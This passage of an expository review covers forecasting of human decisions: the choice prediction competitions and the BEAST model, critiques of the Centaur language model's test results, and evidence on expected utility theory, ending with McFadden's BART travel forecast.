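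They also posted their own baseline models. For described gambles, the best baseline beat all eight entries. It was a version of prospect theory with a softmax rule that accounts for how far apart the two options' payoffs are.

| Model for described gambles | Squared error on published problems (fit) | Squared error on new problems (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic prospect theory (organisers) | 0.0116 | 0.0102 |
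| Winning entry, a logistic regression | 0.0099 | 0.0126 |
| Second-placed entry | 0.0141 | 0.0133 |
| Third-placed entry | 0.0088 | 0.0165 |

The model with the best fit in this table made the worst forecast. Prospect theory's forecast was better than its error suggests, because only 20 people faced each problem, and chance variation in their choices accounts for about 0.008 of every error in the last column. Prospect theory's equivalent number of observations was 81, which means a forecaster would need to observe about 81 people to predict as accurately.

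The response rule accounted for much of the difference. Without one, prospect theory picked the majority's choice in 93% of the new problems but was worth only about two observations, because it always predicts a choice rate of 0% or 100%. Intuition did no better when Erev and colleagues paid 32 Harvard students to predict the same choices after making them themselves. The median student was worth 1.9 observations.

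When people learned from experience, the same stochastic prospect theory did worse than predicting 50% for every problem. It was worth 2.3 observations for the card decks and 2.2 for the buttons, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 for the 50% prediction. The models that did best there assume that people rely on a few past outcomes. A forecaster therefore had to know whether people were choosing from a description or from experience before picking a model, and many real situations involve both. For example, drivers whose cars record how safely they drive may read about the rewards and then experience them.

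### The 2015 competition

Erev, Ert and Ori Plonsky designed the 2015 competition so that one model would have to cover such mixtures. They started with 14 known anomalies, including the Allais pattern, loss aversion and the dislike of unknown probabilities, and defined a space of choice problems wide enough to contain all of them. Students faced each problem 25 times. They had only the description for the first five choices, and after each later choice they saw what both options paid.

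In January, the organisers published their own baseline model and the results for 90 problems. They had picked 30 of these to reproduce the anomalies and drawn the other 60 at random, so that a model couldn't do well by matching famous examples alone. They ran the test experiment on 60 new random problems in April and released its results only after submissions closed in May. Each entry had to predict, from a problem's features, the share of people choosing the second option in each of five blocks of five trials. It also had to reproduce the 14 anomalies and include a clear, short description in words.

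### How BEAST works

The organisers called their baseline BEAST, for Best Estimate And Sampling Tools. It has no curved utility function and no probability weights. A simulated person prefers option A to option B if

$$[BEV_A - BEV_B] + [ST_A - ST_B] + e > 0$$

where $BEV$ is the person's best estimate of an option's expected value, $ST$ is the average of a few outcomes that the person imagines, and $e$ is random noise. When the problem states the probabilities, the best estimate is simply the expected value.

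The person imagines between one and three outcomes for each option, using one of four sampling tools each time:

- The unbiased tool draws an outcome with its real probability or, once there is feedback, recalls a past trial.
- The uniform tool treats all possible outcomes as equally likely.
- The pessimistic tool imagines the worst outcome of each option, provided that a gain is possible and the two worst outcomes are not too similar. Otherwise it works like the uniform tool.
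- The sign tool notices only whether an outcome is a gain or a loss. It replaces every gain with the same positive number, the range of payoffs in the problem, and every loss with the negative of that number.

The Allais-type pair from earlier shows how these parts combine. The table gives the average advantage of the option paying 3 over the option paying 4. The last row is for a person who uses one of the three biased tools 57% of the time, a typical rate in the fitted model before feedback.

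| Part of BEAST | Sure 3 or 80% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 or 20% chance of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Unbiased tool | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Uniform tool | +1.00 | −0.50 |
| Pessimistic tool | +3.00 | −0.50 |
| Sign tool | +0.80 | +0.20 |
| Expected value plus average of the tools | +0.62 | −0.22 |

The person leans towards the 3 in the first choice and the 4 in the second, a pattern that violates independence. Most of the change comes from the pessimistic tool. In the first choice the worst outcomes are 3 and 0, but in the second both are 0, so pessimism no longer favours the 3. The noise is large compared with these numbers, so the model predicts that people will be split, as the students were. Before feedback, they picked the 4 in the first choice 42% of the time and in the second 61% of the time.

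Experience changes the mix of tools. The chance of using a biased tool is

$$P_{\text{bias}} = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 1 + t^{\theta}}$$

where $t$ is the number of trials with feedback, $\theta$ is the person's sensitivity to feedback, and $\beta$ is the initial tendency towards bias, not the inverse temperature of the softmax rule. With $\beta=1.3$ and $\theta=0.5$, the chance falls from 57% to 20% after 19 such trials, and the lean in the first choice shifts from 0.62 towards the 3 to 0.05 towards the 4. In this way a single model can produce anomalies that feedback weakens or reverses.

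To make a forecast with BEAST, a modeller simulates many people with different parameter values and counts their choices. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes a version with 4,000 simulated people. BEAST's six free parameters set the upper limits of the ranges from which each person's values are drawn. The organisers admit that they added some details of the tools after seeing the results for the first 90 problems, so those details could be overfitted to those results.

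### What the entries showed

The test suggests that they mostly weren't. BEAST's squared error rose modestly, from 0.0073 on the published problems to 0.0098 on the new ones. Of the 53 teams that registered, 25 submitted a model. Three entries built on prospect theory, 14 resembled BEAST, seven relied on machine learning or similar statistics, and one modelled memory for past instances. The 12 highest-ranked entries were all variants of BEAST.

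The winning model added a dislike of complicated gambles when the payoffs are far apart and a liking for them when the payoffs are close together. Its error was 0.0089, compared with 0.0183 for a version of expected utility that Erev and colleagues scored afterwards. When they resampled the test problems, 12 other entries were not significantly worse than the winner, so the results support a family of models rather than a single one.

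These 12 entries are not 12 independent confirmations, because the organisers had published BEAST before the deadline and anyone could submit an improved version. Entrants who preferred prospect theory had to adapt it to feedback and unknown probabilities themselves. In 2010, the posted baseline for described gambles was prospect theory, and it also performed best. A competition compares only the models that people build, and a strong published baseline influences which models they build.

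Still, the machine learning entries show that BEAST captured something hard to learn from the data alone. Four of the seven came last. Erev and colleagues later trained a random forest on the 90 published problems. It would also have come last when given only raw features such as payoffs and probabilities, but its error matched BEAST's when they gave it 13 features based on BEAST's assumptions, such as which option pays more most of the time. With only 90 problems to learn from, the algorithm needed features drawn from the theory to predict as well as BEAST did.

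### The 2018 competition

The organisers of the next competition tested this combination directly. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) offered teams 210 problems for training and kept 60 new ones for the test. Forty-six teams registered and 20 submitted models.

| Entry | Rank | Equivalent number of observations |
|---|---|---|
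| Machine learning with BEAST's predictions and assumptions as inputs | 1 | 23.7 |
| Best purely behavioural model, based on BEAST | 2 | 22.7 |
| The one entry without behavioural theory | 16 | 15.2 |

The difference between the first two is not statistically significant, but the entry without theory was significantly worse than the winner. These scores can't be compared with prospect theory's 2010 score of 81, because the problems and the amount of disagreement among people were different.

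The winning team used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The inputs included BEAST's forecast for each problem and separate measures of the tendencies behind that forecast. When Plonsky and colleagues removed either kind of input, accuracy fell. The winning team used BEAST differently in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate BEAST and then adjusted it to the human data, which reduced the squared error on the 2018 test to 0.0048, or 0.0022 below the behavioural baseline. They did this after the test results had become public, so it was a hold-out test, not a forecast.

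BEAST was built to handle feedback, which prospect theory ignores, and this might be its main advantage. Plonsky and colleagues therefore compared the models only on choices with stated probabilities and no feedback. They fitted prospect theory to 182 problems and tested it on 48 others. BEAST, with parameters estimated from the full training data, was worth 15.2 observations, stochastic prospect theory was worth 7.2, and prospect theory without a response rule was worth about one.

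This is strong evidence that BEAST forecasts better than prospect theory on the kinds of choices prospect theory was built to explain. But it isn't a competition result, because BEAST's own developers helped choose and fit the versions of prospect theory after the competition had ended. Open competitions are meant to remove that control. Prospect theory's supporters might have done better with a different weighting function or response rule.

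### BEAST-GB on larger data

The winning combination of BEAST and gradient boosting is now called BEAST-GB. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, November 2025), Plonsky, Apel and colleagues tested it on two large datasets. It predicted more accurately than dozens of existing behavioural models and than neural networks trained on extensive data. So the theory remained useful even when an algorithm had far more than 90 or 210 problems to learn from.

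BEAST-GB also predicted choices in experimental contexts it had not been trained on, and did so better than direct empirical generalisation, which uses the behaviour observed in one context as the prediction for another. This was a harder test than the competitions, whose entrants knew that the new problems would come from the same space and the new participants from the same universities.

A forecast from hundreds of decision trees explains little by itself. In the 2018 competition, however, the winner's predictions correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so BEAST's simpler account covers most of what the winner predicted. *Using Machine Learning to Create an Adaptable, Scalable, and Interpretable Behavioral Model* (2024) presents another compromise, AS-BEAST, which predicts about as well as deep neural networks and better than the original BEAST, and can still be inspected.

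In *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations and the Potential Benefit*, Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) suggest making explanation part of the contest. Entrants would describe their model on one page, from which independent judges would work out what it predicts for new problems. A model would score well only if the judges got its predictions right and the predictions matched what people did. They also propose that journals accept some papers on condition that their authors organise a competition, with the original paper as the first part of a registered report. Erev helped to create BEAST and so has a stake in the argument, but the proposal would put his model through the same test as any other.

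### What competitions leave untested

Participants in the 2015 test experiment earned 39 shekels on average, roughly $10. The organisers had considered using larger, hypothetical sums, but in a pilot study more than 30% of people said they would accept a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 1 and a 10% chance of losing 1,000. The organisers decided that imaginary money produced too many careless answers. That was sensible, but it means nobody has tested the winning models on sums that would change a person's life. The size of the stakes affected choices even within the experiment. Before feedback, students accepted an even chance of winning or losing 1 shekel 49% of the time, but accepted the same bet for 50 shekels only 34% of the time.

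All the problems were lotteries with numerical payoffs. None involved waiting for a reward or sharing it with someone, so predicting them well is weak evidence that a model can predict choices in those domains. The format may also matter, because when researchers described the options in words instead of numbers, machine learning without behavioural theory predicted better than the theory-driven models.

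The main competitions also scored models only on average choice rates, which a model can get right while being wrong about individuals. Erev and colleagues found that students repeated their previous choice 87% of the time before feedback and 83% with it, while BEAST predicted less than 65%. The 2018 competition had a second track for predicting individuals, but only on problems already in the training data. *Beyond Analytic Bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models on individual choices. A variant of prospect theory did best for gains and for gambles that mix gains and losses. The comparison left out BEAST, whose choice probabilities have no simple formula, so it doesn't show which model is better for individuals.

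Entrants also did not have to predict what would happen if someone tried to influence people's choices. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* announced a competition that requires this. Each of two options must give a reward on exactly 25 of 100 trials, and entrants decide when the rewards come, trying to make people choose one option as often as possible. A model that only summarises average behaviour in past experiments may be little help, because entrants must predict how people will respond to a sequence of rewards that nobody has tried before.

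## How a model can pass a test for the wrong reasons

A model can score well on held-out choices without capturing what people value. Test answers may have leaked into its training data, or it may rely on clues that have nothing to do with what people want. Researchers have argued about this most over Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments.

### What Centaur got right

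*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model built on Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's general-purpose language model. The researchers trained Centaur on Psych-101, a collection of 160 experiments described in plain English, which includes about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people and what followed from those choices. Centaur learned to predict each choice from all the text before it. The training left Llama's own parameters fixed and adjusted only a small set of added ones, equal in number to 0.15% of Llama's.

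Binz and colleagues trained on 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. They also tested on experiments that Psych-101 doesn't include. One was a familiar planning task with a new cover story, in which magic carpets replace spaceships. Another, Maggie's farm, added a third option to a familiar two-option task. The experiment furthest from the training data used logic questions based on the American law school entrance test. The table shows the scores converted to the average probability (again a geometric mean) that each model gave to what people actually did.

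| Test | Centaur | Llama without the extra training | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions | 19% | 15% | none |

The specialised models include prospect theory and several reinforcement learning models. On new people, Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

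Some of these wins are easier than they look. Each specialised model had one set of parameters for everybody, whereas researchers usually fit such models to each person. Centaur can adapt to the person because its input includes everything that person has done so far. On Maggie's farm, the specialised model scored hardly better than the 33% expected from guessing among three options, so beating it proves little. The logic questions had no specialised model to compare with Centaur. A model that ignores the cover story would also be unaffected by a new one.

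### Leaked and reused test data

Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which may include published experiments and their results, so a model may reproduce a memorised result instead of predicting it. Centaur's developers checked for this with LogProber, which flags text where a language model's confidence in its predictions rises unusually quickly, and found no sign of it. Testing on results that didn't exist when training ended is a stronger safeguard.

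Later studies can also test a model on data it was trained on. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) scored Centaur on six people from an experiment in its training set. Centaur may well have trained on those same people's choices, yet it did only about as well as a reinforcement learning model.

A test set can also lose its value through reuse. Suppose 100 models, each with a true accuracy of 70%, take a test whose random error has a standard deviation of two percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best model will score about 75%, and a researcher who reports only that one will seem to have made progress. Sifar and Srivastava (2022), in *Over-precise Predictions Cannot Identify Good Choice Models*, suspect that recent models of gambling choices have benefited this way. The criticism doesn't apply to the original entries in the 2010 and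 2015 competitions, because the entrants never saw the test results. It could apply to models that researchers later tuned and scored on the same published data, and testing those models on new choices would show whether it does.

### Shortcuts in past choices

People tend to repeat their last choice, as the students in the 2015 competition did. A model can use that habit to predict choices without any information about the options. Researchers check for this by deleting the information the task requires and seeing whether the model's score falls.

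In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu found that Centaur still beat specialised models when they removed the psychological task, but underperformed in other tasks when they removed the past choices. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices. Centaur's developers had found something similar in two experiments, one on gambles and one on delayed rewards. When they made Centaur predict each choice without the person's earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models.

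In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) ran a harsher version on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. In one task, people learn which trees to plant in two gardens by pressing one key to accept a tree and another to reject it.

| What Liu and Ding did to the text | Tasks on which Centaur still beat the specialised model |
|---|---|
| Deleted the instructions | 4 of 4 |
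| Replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J | 4 of 4 |
| Deleted everything except past choices | 2 of 4 |

Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't really understand instructions. But the text without instructions still describes each tree and the points it earned, so the task isn't hard to guess. The false order is weak evidence too. The participants never received it, and their recorded choices soon show that they aren't following it, so a good forecaster would ignore it. The last row is more worrying, because a bare list of key presses doesn't show what the person was choosing between. Even so, Centaur did significantly better with the full text in every comparison, so it must use some of the other information.

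In 2026, a broader test of Centaur's successors came out more in their favour. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101. They ran eight of them on 27 experiments, deleting more of the text at each step, and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{changed}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{original}}}$$

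Here $k$ is the number of options, and NLL is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gives to the person's actual choice. Guessing scores $\ln k$, which is 0.69 for two options. If a model scores 0.44 with the full text and 0.48 without instructions, $R$ is (0.69 − 0.48)/(0.69 − 0.44), or 0.84.

| What remains in the text | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
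| Past choices and the layout, with placeholders such as "a shape" or "some points" | −0.12 |
| Past choices only, with a minimal instruction | −0.26 |

So these models don't need the instructions, but they do need the details of what people saw and won. Xie and Zhu found that past choices were enough in two sequential tasks, which Oh and Gobet accept, but the result doesn't hold on average.

Shuffling the order of earlier trials hardly changed the predictions in an experiment where people judged unrelated sets of objects. It did change them, as it should, in an experiment where each offer depended on the previous answer.

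This is good evidence against the claim that such models generally ignore the task, although Oh and Gobet didn't run the test on Centaur itself. It doesn't show that past choices contain little information. A negative $R$ means the models did worse than guessing, which can happen because the altered text looks nothing like their training data. Measuring how much information past choices contain would require training a model on those choices alone.

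In familiar experiments, all fourteen tuned models predicted better than the best untuned model in the study, but only three did in 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. The training seems to help mostly with the kinds of experiment it covered.

### Predicting the next choice and making the next choice

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons 100 times. The left button pays out more often for the first 50 presses, and the right button does after that. The person presses left 53 times, then right 47 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the previous press will be right on 98 of the 99 presses after the first. It misses only the switch to the right button, which is the only press that shows the person learning. If the same model generated the presses itself, it would press one button all 100 times.

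Namazova and colleagues therefore made Centaur play whole experiments, feeding its own choices back to it instead of a participant's. In a task like the one above, Centaur predicted choices better than plain Llama, but it adapted less well to the switch when it played alone, and in some runs it never switched. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated learner, while the other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not show this difference. In a card-sorting task outside its training data, it kept using outdated rules and abandoned correct ones far more often than people do.

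The nearest thing to a reply from Centaur's developers is in their original paper, where Binz and colleagues also had Centaur play the horizon task. It earned 54.1 points on average, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people do. Both findings can be true, because a model can match the average human score without exploring more when there is more time to benefit. But the horizon task exists to measure that change, so the test used by Namazova and colleagues is more informative.

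*S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026), a later study of Minitaur, a smaller version of Centaur, supports the same conclusion. It tested Minitaur and seven other models on the horizon task, and all eight responded less than people did to having more choices ahead. In card sorting, Minitaur was the best of seven open models at predicting people, though barely better than guessing. When it played by itself, it picked the right card 28% of the time, while a model that predicted people worse than guessing got 32%. When each model always took its most probable option, Minitaur came first with 34%. The rule that turns probabilities into actions can therefore change which model looks best.

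### The habits of one group

A model can pass every test on one dataset by learning patterns specific to the people in it. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* checks for this by training models on one collection of gambling choices and testing them on another. One collection comes from the 2015 competition and was gathered in a laboratory. The other, choices13k, is the much larger online set that Peterson and colleagues used, with answers from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The table shows the models' squared error on the test problems from each collection.

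| Model | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST, from laboratory data | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Neural network tuned on laboratory data | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| Neural network trained on online data | 0.0194 | 0.0130 |
| Laboratory network with added noise | 0.0143 | 0.0153 |

The networks do much better on the kind of data they were trained on. BEAST is a theory, but its error also more than doubles online.

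Laboratory and online participants differ clearly when one option is plainly better. For example, option A pays $12, $14 or $96 with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%, while option B pays $12, $90 or $96 with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 85%. A gives at least as good a chance as B of reaching any given amount. In 95% of such problems, between 84% and 100% of laboratory participants chose the better option, compared with 62% to 97% of online participants.

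Carelessness would produce this pattern. In the last row of the table, the noise comes from assuming that 27.6% of online workers guess and that the rest choose like the laboratory participants but less decisively, with log-odds 0.62 times as large. If 95% of laboratory participants would take the better option, 86% of the workers who don't guess would too. Including the guessers lowers the share to 76%.

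These two adjustments remove most of the laboratory network's extra error online, so a network trained on choices13k has probably learned, in part, how people answer when they aren't paying much attention. Anyone who took its predictions as a theory of value would mistake carelessness for weak preferences. The adjustments don't prove that the workers were guessing, because the study estimated them from the online choices.

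### Predictions more precise than people

Sifar and Srivastava suggest that another warning sign is a model matching people's choices better than those people match their own choices when asked again. They gave 58 people described gambles from the 2010 competition and repeated half of the problems a week or two later. Across problems, the share of people who gambled the first time correlated at 0.85 with the share who gambled the second time.

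This limits how well any fixed set of predictions can match both sessions. Let $X$ be the choice rates in one session, $Y$ the rates in the other and $Z$ a model's predictions. Their correlations must satisfy

$$r_{ZX} \le r_{XY}\,r_{YZ} + \sqrt{(1-r_{XY}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}$$

If a model's predictions correlate at 0.98 with one session, they can't correlate at more than about 0.94 with the other. So part of the model's fit must be specific to that one session, and a rival that scores 0.95 might be just as good.

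Sifar and Srivastava then fitted 16 models to the competition's data and tested them on their own participants. For average choice rates, even expected value with a response rule came close to the retest benchmark, and no later theory did much better. The models had more room for improvement in predicting individuals, where expected value and expected utility performed close to chance. When people learned about the options by sampling them, a simple sampling model fitted to one session predicted the other well.

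However, the benchmark depends on how many people answer. Only about 29 people repeated each problem, so chance could produce a mean squared difference of up to about 0.014 between the sessions (twice the typical variance of a yes-or-no answer, 0.2, divided by 29), even if nobody's tendencies had changed. The actual difference was 0.0116. With thousands of people per problem, average choice rates would be much steadier, and a correlation of 0.98 wouldn't be suspicious. The argument supports measuring retest agreement in each dataset, but it doesn't establish a general limit of 0.85. Any limit also depends on the information a model receives, so Centaur, which is also given the person's earlier choices, can legitimately exceed it.

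### Prediction without a mechanism

Some critics would still object if Centaur passed all of these checks. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that successful prediction doesn't imply successful explanation, and that explanation is the main goal of cognitive science. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a model that behaves like people also works the way people do.

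*Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) argues that a theory of cognition has to provide mechanisms, and that Centaur provides none. It also argues that real theories rule things out. For example, no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but Centaur could learn to predict people with such memories if it were trained on their data. The paper considers Centaur a model of behaviour, not of cognition.

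The criticism about ruling things out concerns restrictiveness, and it applies more to Centaur's training method than to the finished model. Once its parameters are fixed, Centaur makes definite predictions that can fail, as prospect theory does when $\gamma$ is set at 0.61. The lack of a mechanism is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know what people value, because Centaur gives a probability for each answer but no measure of how much the person wants anything.

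Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a theory and a tool for finding one. In their demonstration, people choose between two products, each rated good or bad by four experts of differing reliability. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people count the good ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formula, which scored 181.7 on a version of the Akaike criterion where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5. They then looked at choices that Centaur had predicted and the formula had missed, and found that people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, the formula's score improved to 71.7.

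The new formula is as accurate as Centaur, and anyone can see how much weight it gives each expert. Oh and Gobet recommend using their own models in this way, as estimates of the ceiling rather than as theories. These estimates show where a theory is missing something predictable, at least in the kinds of experiment the models trained on. But Centaur's developers revised their formula after seeing the same choices they scored it on, so it accommodates those choices and has not yet predicted anyone else's.

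## The record of expected utility

Economists test three different claims under the name of utility maximisation, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that people choose consistently, so that some utility function could describe all their choices. The second is that they weigh the utility of each uncertain outcome by its probability, as the expected utility formula requires. The third is that a model that adds random noise to utility can predict what a population will do, even when an option is new. A person's choices can fit the first claim but not the second. The third can hold where there is no risk, for example when commuters choose between a car and a train.

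### Consistent choice

Suppose someone spends 12 a week on coffee and tea. In the first week a coffee costs 1 and a tea costs 2, and they buy two coffees and five teas. In the second week the prices swap, and they buy five coffees and two teas. The second week's basket would have cost only 9 in the first week, so they revealed a preference for the first basket by choosing it instead. The first basket would also have cost only 9 in the second week, so they then revealed the opposite preference. No utility function in which more is better can describe both choices.

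A revealed-preference test looks for cycles in a person's choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that if there are none, some well-behaved utility function fits every choice exactly. The test uses no parameters or response rule, so a researcher can adjust very little after seeing the data.

The test can still be too easy to pass. Only a third of the baskets that use up either week's budget are affordable in the other week, so someone who spent at random would fail only one time in nine. If the second week's budget doubles to 24, every basket from the first week becomes affordable in the second, but almost nothing bought in the second week would have been affordable in the first, so a random spender would almost never fail. Household spending surveys often have this problem because incomes change more from year to year than relative prices do.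 A high pass rate in such data is therefore weak evidence of consistency.

James Andreoni and John Miller avoided the problem in *Giving According to GARP* (2002) by choosing budgets that cross. They asked 176 students to divide tokens between themselves and someone else, and varied how much each token was worth to the two people. About 90% of the students made choices with no cycles. Random choices on the eight budgets that most of them faced would have passed about 22% of the time. Selten's measure, which subtracts the second figure from the first, is 0.68, so an easy test does not explain the students' consistency.

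The general public does less well. Syngjoo Choi and colleagues, in *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices about how to split money between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. They scored each person by how far the budgets would have to shrink before the cycles disappeared, with 1 for perfect consistency. The average was 0.88, compared with 0.66 for random choices. Researchers should decide before the test how much inconsistency they will tolerate, because that determines whether 0.88 counts as a pass.

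Even a perfect score would not show that people maximise expected utility, because someone who follows prospect theory with a reference point of zero would also choose between these accounts without cycles.

### Why no utility function fits the Allais choices

The expected utility formula makes a stricter prediction, and the Allais choices contradict it whatever utilities people have. Kahneman and Tversky used this version in 1979, with hypothetical money:

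| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing |

In the first choice, 82% of people took option 1. In the second, 83% took option 2. If someone who maximises expected utility takes the sure 2,400, then

$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

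Subtracting $0.66\,u(2400)$ from both sides gives

$$0.34\,u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0)$$

If the same person takes option 2 in the second choice, then

$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.67\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400) + 0.66\,u(0)$$

and subtracting $0.66\,u(0)$ gives

$$0.33\,u(2500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.34\,u(2400)$$

This is the previous inequality reversed. The derivation never used the shape of $u$, so a different curve won't help.

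A softmax rule will not reconcile expected utility with these choices either. The gap in expected utility between option 1 and option 2 is $0.34\,u(2400) - 0.33\,u(2500) - 0.01\,u(0)$ in both choices. If people are equally consistent in both, softmax predicts that the same share will take option 1 each time, even if utilities differ from person to person. The actual shares were 82% and 17%.

Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko pooled past experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (2022) and found the pattern mainly with large hypothetical prizes and a middle prize close to the top one. In some other designs it reversed. This is a problem for theories built to explain the usual pattern, but it doesn't support expected utility, which rules out a systematic shift in either direction.

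Expected utility can still be useful for forecasting, as it was in Stahl's small samples, although its completeness on the Zurich gains was well below prospect theory's.

### Rabin's calibration argument

In economics textbooks, utility usually depends on a person's total wealth, and people avoid risk because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. Matthew Rabin showed in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000) that this can't be why people turn down small bets.

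Suppose a person refuses a coin toss that would win them $110 or lose them $100, and would refuse it at any level of wealth $w$. The $110 must then add no more utility than losing $100 takes away. Write $u'$ for marginal utility, the value of one more dollar. Because the utility curve flattens as wealth rises,

$$110\,u'(w+110) \le u(w+110)-u(w) \le u(w)-u(w-100) \le 100\,u'(w-100)$$

The two ends of this chain are $210 apart, so every extra $210 of wealth cuts the value of a further dollar to at most 10/11 of what it was.

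This decline is tiny for one bet but compounds quickly. Measured in dollars at their present value to the person, the first $210 of a prize is worth at most 210, the next $210 at most 191, and so on. Even an infinite prize is worth no more than

$$210 \times \left(1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots\right) = 2{,}310$$

By the same reasoning, each further $210 lost hurts at least 10% more than the one before. Losing $1,680, which is eight such steps, lowers utility by at least 2,401 units. The person must therefore refuse a coin toss between losing $1,680 and winning a billion dollars. Rabin's tighter calculation gives the same result for a loss of $1,000. Many people would refuse the small bet, but almost nobody would refuse one like this.

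James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj replied that expected utility theory doesn't require utility to depend on total wealth. If it depends on the gain or loss from each bet, someone can refuse the small bet every time without implying a steep utility curve over wealth. That is correct, and laboratory tests such as Stahl's define utility over prizes. However, a forecaster has to decide in advance whether utility depends on wealth or prizes, just as they have to settle any other part of how outcomes are defined.

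### The same household, insured twice

People who buy insurance are often cautious over small stakes. Justin Sydnor's *(Over)insuring Modest Risks* (2010) studied how American homeowners chose a deductible, the part of each claim that they pay themselves. A typical customer paid about $100 a year to lower the deductible from $1,000 to $500. Fewer than 5% made a claim in a year, so the extra $500 of cover was worth less than $25 a year on average.

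Suppose the utility curve is $u(x)=-e^{-rx}$, where a larger $r$ means more aversion to risk. With a 5% chance of one claim, paying the $100 makes sense only if $r$ is at least about 0.002. But someone with an $r$ that high would refuse a coin toss that might lose them $350, however large the prize.

Suppose the same household refuses to pay $35 to lower its car deductible from $500 to $250, when its chance of a claim is 10%. This choice implies an $r$ of no more than about 0.001. No single level of risk aversion fits both decisions, so an analyst who estimated it from the home policy would wrongly predict that the household would pay the $35.

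Levon Barseghyan, Jeffrey Prince and Joshua Teitelbaum ran this kind of test on real insurance policies in *Are Risk Preferences Stable across Contexts?* (2011). For each household, they worked out the range of risk aversion that could explain each of its three deductibles, one for home insurance and two for different kinds of car insurance. The three ranges overlapped for only about a quarter of households, and many households were more cautious about their homes than about their cars. The test assumes that households know how likely they are to claim, so some of the failures may reflect wrong beliefs about accidents rather than unstable preferences.

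Liran Einav and colleagues tested a weaker prediction in *How General Are Risk Preferences?* (2012). They used the choices that employees of the aluminium company Alcoa made about five kinds of insurance and their retirement savings. They mainly checked whether people who were more cautious than their colleagues in one choice were also more cautious in the others, without requiring each person's level of risk aversion to stay the same. This held across the insurance choices, and a person's other insurance choices predicted a given one better than demographic details did. The link with retirement investments was much weaker. At most about 30% of employees made six choices that a single level of risk aversion could explain. An insurer could use choices on one policy to guess which customers will want more cover on another, but it couldn't safely use the $r$ estimated from the first policy to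 predict choices on the second.

### The BART forecast

Random utility models drop the assumption that people always choose the option with the highest measured utility. Each option's utility is $V_k+\varepsilon_k$, where $V_k$ depends on things the modeller can measure and $\varepsilon_k$ is random. One standard assumption about $\varepsilon_k$ leads to the softmax rule. Daniel McFadden developed this approach for practical use and based his forecast for San Francisco's BART rail system on it.

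*The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* (McFadden 2002) reports that the official forecast was for BART to carry about 15% of work trips, while McFadden's team forecast 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. BART had also expected 258,500 riders that year, about twice the 131,400 it got (ACCESS Magazine 2016).

The original report of the test is less favorable. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) describes a model he estimated from data on 771 workers before BART was available. Its utility function included cost relative to wages, travel time, walking time, waiting time and household characteristics. A minute of walking, for instance, counted as much as 2.43 minutes' wages. Train then used the model to predict how a sample of workers would travel after BART opened.

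| Way of getting to work | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, without walking to BART | Actual, without walking to BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% | – | – |
| BART, reached by car or bus | 4.8% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

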